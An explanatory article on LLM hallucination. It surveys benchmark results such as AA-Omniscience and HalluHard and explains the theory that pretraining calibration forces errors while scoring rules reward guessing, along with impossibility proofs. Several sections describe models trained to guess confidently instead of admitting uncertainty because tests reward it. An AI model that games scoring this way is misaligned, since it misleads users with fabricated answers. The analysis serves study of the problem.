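The newer o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, although it also answered more questions correctly. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong, and the figures fit that explanation. If both columns are percentages of all the questions, o1 left 37% without a right or wrong answer, while o3 left only 8%. By the AA-Omniscience formula, o1's hallucination rate would be 30% and o3's 80%. The smaller o4-mini answered fewer questions correctly than o1 and guessed more often.

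Each of the three reports found a real increase in wrong answers on some measure. But in the two later ones, the main change was that models stopped declining questions, and post-training can make models decline more or less often.

### What has happened since

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, mostly because it knew more than the others. Scores have kept rising. The figures for September 2026 come from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and those for November from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

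| Date | Version | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | 1 | 4.8, Claude 4.1 Opus | 39%, Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 26% or 28%, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| April 2026 | 1 | 33, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57%, GPT-5.5 | 17%, Grok 4.20 |
| September 2026 | 1 | 44, GPT-6 Astra | 67%, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1%, MiniCPM5-1B |
| Early November 2026 | 1.1 | 54, Gemini 4 Carbon | 68%, Claude Fable 5.1 | 4%, Gemini 4 Argon |

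(Artificial Analysis gave both figures for Haiku in the same announcement.)

The scores in the last row aren't directly comparable with the others, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026. *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46, so no fixed correction will convert scores from one version to the other. Small differences mean little even within version 1, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the model that grades the answers in August, though it reports that this changed its overall index by less than a point for most models.

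Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions from this widely used test, and has checked for contamination by comparing 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If developers had trained on the published answers, the public scores should have been higher.

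Accuracy and hallucination rate often didn't move together during the year. The benchmark's paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, reports 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, so about 49% of its answers were wrong. By April, GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate, 86%, but only 37% of its answers were wrong. OpenAI's newer model could answer many more questions correctly, and it was slightly more likely to guess when it couldn't. That is progress for users who want fewer false answers, but it doesn't show models getting better at declining to answer when they would be wrong.

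Google's Gemini 4 models showed the opposite pattern. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and under 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or none to the remaining 37%. Claude Fable 5.1 got more right (68%) but also far more wrong (about 22%), which is a hallucination rate of about 69%.

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the best net score, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate, 4%, on Artificial Analysis's own measure. Argon isn't among the top three net scores, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its low rate comes with frequent abstention. Google also says that Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims than Argon, which could be true in long answers even though Argon hallucinates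 less on short factual questions.

We can't tell from GPT-5.5 or the Gemini 4 models whether making models larger stops them hallucinating, because the companies don't publish these models' sizes. But hallucination rates ranged from 4% to 86% among leading models within about seven months. That range is very hard to explain by size, and easier to explain if developers differ in how much they reward models for declining to answer.

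### Bigger models know more, but don't always guess less

Size clearly helps with accuracy. The March 2026 data in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* include six sizes of the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3.5:

| Parameters, in billions | 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 27 | 122 | 397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1% | 13% | 15% | 21% | 25% | 31% |

At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 nano got 18% right, GPT-5 mini 24% and the full GPT-5 41%. If a family's hallucination rate stayed at 80% at every size, a model with 1% accuracy would answer 79% of the questions wrong, and one with 31% accuracy would answer 55% wrong. So larger models can give fewer false answers without getting better at abstaining. But accuracy rises slowly with size. Going from 4 to 397 billion parameters, almost a hundredfold increase, added only 18 points, and the larger model still got only 31% of the questions right.

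The hallucination rate doesn't track size nearly as closely. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, had the lowest rate of all, while the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus both had rates of 48%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

It is less obvious why reasoning raised accuracy. GPT-5.2 got 29% of the questions right without reasoning and 44% at its highest setting, though the test allows no search and a model can't deduce an arbitrary fact. Writing out related facts may help it recall the right one or rule out wrong candidates. It may also attempt more questions when it reasons, which would raise accuracy because some guesses are right. We can't distinguish these explanations from the accuracy data alone.

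### When the model has to cite its sources

AA-Omniscience tests short answers, but people often want several paragraphs with references. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test these longer answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model under test answers, another LLM reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

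An automatic judge then extracts individual claims, searches for each cited source and reads its full text where possible, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. For code, where citations are rare, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and a single one fails the whole answer. To save money, the researchers used only 100 questions from each of the other three fields and checked at most five claims per answer.

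Two postgraduate students checked the judge on more than 120 claims about research papers. It agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the source was right, but only 88% on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question, so some of these cases are hard for people too. The judge is good enough to compare models that are 20 points apart, but differences of two or three points don't mean much.

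In contrast to AA-Omniscience, hallucination fell with size in every family for which HalluHard includes three sizes:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, standard) | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience but the highest in its family on HalluHard. Both results can be right, because AA-Omniscience rewards Haiku for declining questions it can't answer, while HalluHard requires a full answer with citations. Fan and colleagues observe that models abstain much less in long answers than in short ones. Once a model starts a long answer, its score depends mainly on what it knows, which puts small models at a disadvantage.

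The later GPT-5.2 had an average hallucination rate of 58.8% without reasoning, 13 points below GPT-5, and 53.8% with reasoning. But increasing the amount of reasoning had no consistent effect. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, then rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its ordinary one. Models that reason more also write longer answers with more claims, so their answers can contain more false statements even when the rate stays the same.

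Errors also carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer came up again later in the conversation. In the fields that need citations, the hallucination rate rose with each turn, probably because the model's earlier mistakes become part of its input and nothing marks them as mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

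### Why real sources still get misreported

Web search cut the average rate substantially, but very unevenly:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

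Search didn't reduce hallucinations for GPT-5.2 on legal questions or for Claude on code. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents before answering. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from that study, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the systems and the scoring differ.

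The errors that remain are mostly of a different kind from the one in *Mata v. Avianca*. On the research questions, search reduced references that were wrong or didn't exist from 28.1% of GPT-5.2's claims to 6.4%, and from 38.6% of Claude's to 7.0%. Subtracting these from the total hallucination rates leaves the claims that cite a real source but misreport it:

| Model | Real source, unsupported claim | As a share of claims with a real source |
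|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 47% | 66% |
| The same, with search | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 74% |
| The same, with search | 23% | 24% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited real papers in place of many invented ones, but about half of what it wrote about the real papers still had no support in them. HalluHard gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper was real and correctly cited, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

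Fan and colleagues' explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models' search tools couldn't open from the links they found. A model that can't open a paper has only the title and perhaps a summary, and fills in the rest. It is also less likely to have learned a paper's details than its title in pretraining, because titles appear all over the web and the details usually appear only in the full text. Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably accounts for some of Claude's advantage, and Claude may have been choosing sources it could read.

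If so, much of this error comes from an incomplete search tool. A tool that returns a link without the text is not much use for checking what the text contains. Fan and colleagues expect better retrieval and more checking to reduce these errors, but they are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, a model may correctly describe a cancer drug but cite a guideline that doesn't contain that information. HalluHard counts this as a hallucination, which makes sense in law and research, where the citation is part of the claim. But it also means that HalluHard's hallucination rates are higher than the share of statements that are false.

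### Obscure facts, invented things and nonsense questions

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Some questions were about real but little-known things, such as a paper with fewer than 50 citations or a work by a minor artist in a local gallery. Others were worded the same way but were about papers and artworks that the researchers had made up.

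The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the obscure ones. One would expect the opposite if models made something up whenever they lacked the answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain nothing about an invented title but just enough about an obscure one to make a guess worthwhile. The effect of reasoning again differed between developers. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning on, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

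A question can also be impossible to answer because it makes no sense. Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench* (2026) consists of questions in confident professional language that combine real terms in meaningless ways. It scores whether a model objects, objects partly or answers as if the question made sense. Many models answered as if it did, though Anthropic's did considerably better than most. Longer reasoning brought little improvement, much as it did when Wu and colleagues tested requests that couldn't work as stated.

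A model may decline to describe a made-up painting and still accept a made-up method of financial analysis. The painting's unfamiliar name reveals the problem, but the method is described in familiar words, so the model has to recognize that their combination is meaningless. Like the semantic illusions, BullshitBench can't identify a model that objects to everything, so its scores are best read alongside those from a test such as AA-Omniscience, where every question has an answer and refusing to give it earns no points.

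## What causes hallucination?

A base model trained only on true statements would still produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this claim. They argue separately that post-training ought to remove guesses, but that the tests that AI companies compete on reward them. The first claim is a theorem, so the only question is whether its assumptions hold for real models. The second is about how companies train their models, so it needs evidence about what they do in practice.

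The theorem is less obvious than it sounds, because a model can avoid ever stating a falsehood by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating true sentences from its training text. But such a model is bad at predicting text it hasn't seen, which is the purpose of pretraining. The theorem concerns models that are reasonably good at this prediction.

### Turning a writer into a judge

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible statements into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each. Real text follows a probability distribution p, and the model has learned its own distribution, p̂. The researchers assume that real text contains no errors, so p is zero for every statement in E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E, which is the chance that a statement the model generates is false.

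They then define a second task, Is-It-Valid (IIV), in which a classifier labels a statement as valid or not. Half of the time, the statement comes from real text, so it is valid. The other half of the time, it is drawn from E, with every error equally likely. A coin toss would be wrong half of the time.

Any language model can do this task without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The threshold, 1/|E|, is the probability each error would have if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. If err_iiv is the share of wrong labels, then for any base model:

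err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is tiny when false statements far outnumber true ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold and their total probability in real text. So a well-calibrated model whose probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones must generate false ones.

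The proof considers the two mistakes the classifier can make. One is to accept a false statement. Each false statement appears in the IIV task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability p̂ above 1/|E|, which is twice its probability in the task.

The other mistake is to reject a true statement. If the rejected true statements make up a share m of real text, they make up m/2 of the IIV task, which explains the factor of 2 in the formula. If δ is zero, the model must also give a total probability of m to everything below the threshold. True statements can take up very little of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to false statements.

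Suppose, for example, real text consists of the birthdays of 100 people, all mentioned equally often, and the training text covered 80 of them. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones, since each person has 364 wrong dates. One possible model gives the right date for the 80 people and spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 20. Each statement about those 20 people gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The classifier therefore rejects the 20 missing birthdays along with the wrong dates.

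| Model | Wrong labels (err_iiv) | Miscalibration (δ) | Lowest error rate the formula allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses dates for the 20 missing people | 10% | 0% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Repeats only the 80 birthdays it has seen | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row counts "I don't know" as one more valid statement that never appears in real text. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the formula against similar extreme cases in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. The two models that never err are consistent with the formula because they are badly calibrated.

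### Why pretraining leads to guessing

Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over real text, which heavily penalises both of the error-free models in the table. The second model gives the 20 missing birthdays a probability of zero. Because −log 0 is infinite, a single new obituary that gave one of those birthdays would make the model's average loss infinite.

The same pressure acts on less extreme models. Let A be the set of statements above the threshold. Suppose we multiply the probability of everything in A by 1 + α and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. For a small α, the average loss changes by about α · (p̂(A) − p(A)). If the model gives A too much or too little probability, a slight correction therefore reduces the loss. No such correction is left to make once p̂(A) equals p(A), which means that δ is zero. Training should therefore push δ towards zero in any model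 flexible enough to make this adjustment.

A model can have a small δ and still be poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. A model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero, just as a weather forecaster could be calibrated in a minimal sense by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every day.

The errors come from fitting the distribution of text. A system that composed entire paragraphs at once would face the same bound as one that generates a token at a time, because any distribution over whole statements is mathematically equivalent to a series of next-token probabilities. The argument also does not depend on the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current LLMs, although a particular architecture may add errors of its own.

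### Facts that appear only once

Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model whose training data doesn't include a person's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

Whatever the classifier does with dates for a person missing from the training data, it will be wrong half of the time on average. For example, rejecting every date means rejecting the right one, while accepting every date means accepting all the wrong ones. Doubling this error rate gives 1, so the bound on err is roughly the share of birthday statements in real text that concern people missing from the training data.

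Good–Turing estimation uses the training text to estimate the share of those statements, which nobody can count directly. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the fraction of samples that occur exactly once. Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 birthday statements, 200 of them about people who appear only once. The chance that a randomly chosen statement concerns someone the other 999 don't mention is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A new statement from outside the corpus is in almost the same position as the chosen one, so the chance that it concerns someone new is also about 20%.

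The theory's best-known result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The unavoidable errors concern birthdays that are missing from the training data, and the model may have memorised all the ones that appear once. The number of facts that appear once only helps to estimate how many others are missing. The percentages are shares of statements rather than of people, so a celebrity's birthday counts every time it appears.

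The exact version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some small terms. With s as the share of facts that appear once and N as the number of training examples, the formula for birthdays is:

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The second term is about half a percentage point. The third is about 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. With s at 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is therefore about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its training text and picks random dates for everyone else. Its error rate is close to s, so the bound can't be much higher.

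That model sometimes outputs "I don't know", but only as often as that answer follows the same question in real text. Its abstentions reflect how often the writers didn't know, and they usually did, or they wouldn't have written about the subject.

The idea of counting facts that appear only once comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a named restaurant because of its good reviews. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences will produce many believable accounts of lunches that never happened. If half of such accounts appear only once in the training text, about half of those a calibrated model generates should be false.

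The earlier theorem did not cover prompts or "I don't know" responses. It was also useful only for facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, because its simplest version subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. That ratio is tiny for facts about what people ate for lunch. For birthdays it is 1/364, which lowers the bound by 82 percentage points, so the theorem gives no minimum hallucination rate for a corpus in which 20% of facts appear once. The same ratio lowers the newer bound by only half a percentage point.

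Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references to publications, because few references appear only once in the training data. Even a paper that no one cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Yet invented references and court cases are among the most notorious hallucinations, so the theorem explains the nonexistent cases in *Mata v. Avianca* much less well than wrong birthdays.

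Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity is another cause. A model may have more parameters than there are research papers, but it also needs those parameters to store everything else it has learned. If so, they point out, a database could help even if it contained only the training text.

The theorem better fits the errors that Fan and colleagues found in claims about real papers, since a paper's details, unlike its title, may appear only once.

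More training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows, because a larger collection contains new rare items as well as more copies of the old ones. Developers also remove duplicate pages from their training text.

### When there is a pattern but the model misses it

Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK follows a simple rule, so missing facts can't explain DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to a poor model, meaning that either the model family can't represent the rule, or it can but this particular model has learned it badly.

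The bound for the first case uses opt, the lowest IIV error rate that any model in the family could reach. For multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer, the bound becomes err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt. For the trigram model choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", opt is 1/2 and C is 2, so the minimum error rate is again 1/2.

The letter-counting mistake belongs to the second case if reasoning models and ordinary chat models count as one family, since DeepSeek-R1 got the answer right by spelling out the word. If the family includes only models that must answer immediately, the mistake could be a limit of the whole family. The mathematics doesn't determine which definition of the family to use.

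Kalai and colleagues list several further causes:

- Training text contains mistakes and myths, which a model can copy.
- Some questions are computationally hard, such as asking for the content of a securely encrypted message without the key.
- A prompt may differ from the training text, as in "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?"

The last example is a lure question like those on the CRT, so this theory connects hallucinations and reflection failures in one place. But Kalai and colleagues mention it only as a possible cause of errors and derive no separate formula for it. McCoy and colleagues' work on probable and improbable answers explains more about why a model would give the usual answer to an unusual question.

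The theory also does little to explain why some summaries contradict their source documents. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for such errors, because a system could check each sentence against the document and remove the false ones.

### Why post-training leaves the problem in place

Post-training does not necessarily preserve the calibration that pretraining creates. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. A model that no longer imitates the distribution of text can abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that even a simple program with a list of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything else.

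"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that chatbots still guess because of how tests award marks. When a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", even a blind guess at a birthday has a higher expected score. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. The exception was WildBench, in which an LLM grades answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user should score 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some hallucinations should score 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly false answer.

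Adding another hallucination test may not change much. A developer can measure a habit such as starting too many answers with "Certainly" and train it away without affecting other scores, but abstaining more often lowers a model's score on nearly every major test. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the existing tests award marks.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold that the test sets. A right answer still earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is then:

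c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip, since it would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of two thirds.)

| Confidence | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 | Abstain |
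| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = +0.20 | Answer |

A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in the net score on AA-Omniscience. Horokh and Rizzo point out that this scoring still rewards a model for guessing whenever it is more than half sure. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

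Several human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties for wrong answers and told students about them in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues think it is important to tell models too. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that often declines to answer and one that usually guesses can each score best under some penalty, so developers will disagree about which penalty is fair. Stating the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions lets a single model adapt to different thresholds. An auditor can check whether it does by raising the threshold and seeing whether wrong answers become rarer.

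Horokh and Rizzo describe an experiment that tested the effect of scoring rules without training any models. It used SimpleQA questions to test Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the modified version, each model answered every question twice. If the model judged that its two answers agreed, the first one counted. Otherwise, the result was "I don't know". This reduced the number of hallucinations, but also the number of correct answers.

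The modification lowered scores when the prompt didn't describe the scoring system, and raised them when the prompt explained that abstaining would earn partial credit. This difference is largely due to the scoring rules. If the modification removes 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones out of 100, the score falls by 5 points on a test of accuracy and rises by 10 on a test that deducts a point per error. Explaining the partial credit in the prompt was also enough to make all four models abstain more often. This result is more informative because it shows that the models could already adjust how much they guessed, with no change to their parameters.

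### Weak points in the theory

The theorem covers base models, but most people use post-trained ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The theorem explains how false statements arise, but it can't predict how often a post-trained chatbot will make them.

Even for base models, the result depends on δ being small. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise states that simple counts from the training data can be used to estimate hallucination rates if a model is sufficiently calibrated. Kalai and colleagues support the assumption with their argument about the training loss and with OpenAI's charts for GPT-4. But those charts cover multiple-choice questions, and as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, choosing among four options is different from generating facts. A direct check would compare the shares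 of real and generated text that lie above the threshold. This is feasible for birthdays, where |E| is easy to count, but much harder for open-ended claims.

The assumption that training text is free of errors is false, but it doesn't weaken the argument. Kalai and colleagues expect mistakes in the text to raise a model's error rate, so leaving them out makes the lower bound on that rate conservative.

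A more awkward simplification is to treat every response as either valid or an error. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented. If each of 50 independent claims has a 2% chance of being false, the biography has a 64% chance of containing at least one falsehood, even though nearly all of it would be accurate. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, makes a similar criticism of tests that detect hallucinations, because a single yes-or-no label ignores partial errors and how serious they are. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest counting degrees of hallucination in long answers. They also note that a model can express uncertainty without saying "I don't know", by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question.

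The case against benchmarks has the largest gap in its evidence. Co-author Santosh Vempala called the work by Kalai and colleagues "entirely theoretical" in a talk. Its survey of ten benchmarks shows how tests award marks, but not that companies train their models to maximise those marks, or that such training causes hallucinations. Companies might instead reward guessing because human raters prefer confident answers, or they might have given abstention a low priority.

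Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience vary widely between models, which fits the idea that training affects how often a model guesses. But the developers all faced much the same leaderboards, so the variation also suggests that leaderboards don't force them to encourage guessing. Experiments that change the rewards during training test the effect of training more directly.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives incentives a smaller role. In its account, theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which bad scoring rules increase. This is compatible with the first half of Kalai and colleagues' theory if the baseline refers to base models. The paper adds little independent evidence about scoring, since all eight benchmarks it names are among the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined.

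*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation and argues that the transformer architecture causes hallucination, while incentives can change only how it appears. Its evidence is earlier work by the same researchers, which reports that adding an outside component, a "Licensing Oracle", was the only way to eliminate hallucination.

This rebuttal has two weaknesses. First, the bound on base models applies to any architecture, so replacing the transformer wouldn't remove the errors it describes. Second, if adding an outside component solves the problem, then under the four diagnoses the problem is a missing component rather than a structural gap. The rebuttal's claim that better rewards may not be enough is stronger, because Kalai and colleagues' paper doesn't show that they would be.

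Later theoretical work has tried to separate whether a model must hallucinate from how often it does. *Innovation* (2026) observes that a calibrated model gives some probability to every true statement. If any true statement is missing from the training text, the model must give some probability to statements it has never seen, which the paper calls innovating. With high probability, a fixed fraction of what it gives to unseen statements must then go to false ones. The rate of hallucination therefore depends on how often the model innovates. A developer could lower that rate by making the model less likely to produce new statements, but this would also remove some true ones.

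### Which diagnosis does each half support?

The pretraining half points to different diagnoses for different errors. A larger model still can't learn a birthday that isn't in its training text, so a scaling shortfall is a poor explanation for errors about missing facts. If the date is available elsewhere, search can find it, so the failure comes from a missing component. Letter-counting errors also seem to come from a missing component, because writing out the letters fixed them. A scaling shortfall is still plausible for facts that were in the training text but that a small model failed to store.

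The theorem's limit applies to base models of any size and architecture, but it comes from the goal of matching real text, and post-training can change that goal in the same network. The gap would therefore be structural only for a system that had to remain a calibrated base model.

The argument about scoring supports the view that poor incentives cause hallucination. Bigger models and better search can reduce the number of questions a model can't answer, but Kalai and colleagues expect some to remain unanswerable regardless of size, search or reasoning. On those questions, a model scored only on right or wrong answers will always do better by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

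Changing the scoring rule makes abstention worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain on the questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right but has no information about which 60. If it declined half of the questions, it would lose about 30 right answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones, and the answers it still gave would be no more reliable than before. Better incentives can therefore fix hallucination only to the extent that the model has information about whether its answer is likely to be right.

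## Is some hallucination unavoidable in principle?

The pretraining bound covers only base models, so it leaves open whether further training could produce a chatbot that never states a falsehood. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that it could not, because no computer program can be right about everything. Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

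### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu and colleagues imagine a world in which every question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). They treat a model as a function h that gives an answer h(s) to each question, and assume that both h and f are computable. They say the model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, h(s) differs from f(s) for at least one question.

Now take any list of models that a program could generate, even an infinite one. Number the models and the questions, and write every model's answers in a table. With one-digit answers, the table might begin like this:

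| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 6 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **7** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 0 | **3** |
| Truth, f | 5 | 8 | 4 |

Each correct answer in the bottom row is the number on the diagonal plus 1. Model 0 answers 4 to question 0, so the correct answer is 5. Model 1 answers 7 to question 1, so the correct answer is 8. However long the list, each model is wrong about the question that shares its number. The correct answers are still computable, because a program can find the answer to question i by running model i on it and adding 1 to the result.

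Training for longer doesn't help, because the list has a separate row for each stage of each model's training. The definition of f isn't circular, even though the models learn from examples of f and f depends on the models. Xu and colleagues number the rows so that a model trained on the first n questions never comes before row n. When the construction reaches that model's row, it has already set the answers the model learns from, and it tests the model on a question that wasn't among them.

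A stronger version makes the correct answer to question i differ from the answers of models 0 to i. The correct answers in the table already meet this condition, since 8 differs from both 6 and 7, and 4 differs from 1, 9 and 3. Model i is then wrong about every question from number i onwards, so each model makes infinitely many errors. The same argument works for a list containing only one model, so for every computable model there is some set of correct answers for which it makes infinitely many errors.

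### The model comes first and the truth second

The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks or text, so it applies equally to a search engine, and to the human brain if a program could reproduce what brains do. Xu and colleagues regard this generality as a strength, since the result holds whatever the architecture, training or prompt. But it also means that the theorem doesn't show a limit specific to LLMs, and replacing them with a different kind of AI wouldn't remove the limit.

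The construction starts with the models and then defines the correct answers so that each model gets some wrong. Because it works in that order, it proves that each model fails in some possible world, but not that each fails on the questions people ask in this one. Xu and colleagues try to bridge this gap by observing that their formal world is part of the real world. That isn't enough, because people don't need chatbots to answer the kind of question the proof relies on, such as one whose correct answer is defined as the model's own answer plus one.

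Some of their other examples don't rely on a truth constructed for the argument. No program can decide, for every pair of formulas in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other. A model whose running time grows only as a power of n can't list all 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet once n is large, and for n = 20 there are already 1,048,576 of them. People have these limits too, and leaving a list unfinished is a different kind of failure from inventing a court case.

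In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) object that this definition of hallucination makes the impossibility much easier to prove, because it requires a model to learn the truth completely. No one who has seen only the start of an arbitrary sequence of 0s and 1s can know the next digit, yet a wrong guess would count as a hallucination.

Xu and colleagues exempt models that can consult a knowledge base or a search engine, because these models get information about the truth from outside their training examples. The exemption seems too broad if the source is fixed, because a model with a fixed database is still a computable system and the construction works on it as well.

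### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* presents a version of the diagonal argument and infers from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because a model can make infinitely many errors that users rarely see. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the 20th makes infinitely many errors, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

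Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, formalize and prove this observation. They strengthen the diagonal result by constructing a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They then prove that, whatever the ground truth is, a suitable training method can make the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily small, provided there are enough training examples with acceptable answers, drawn from the same distribution as users' questions.

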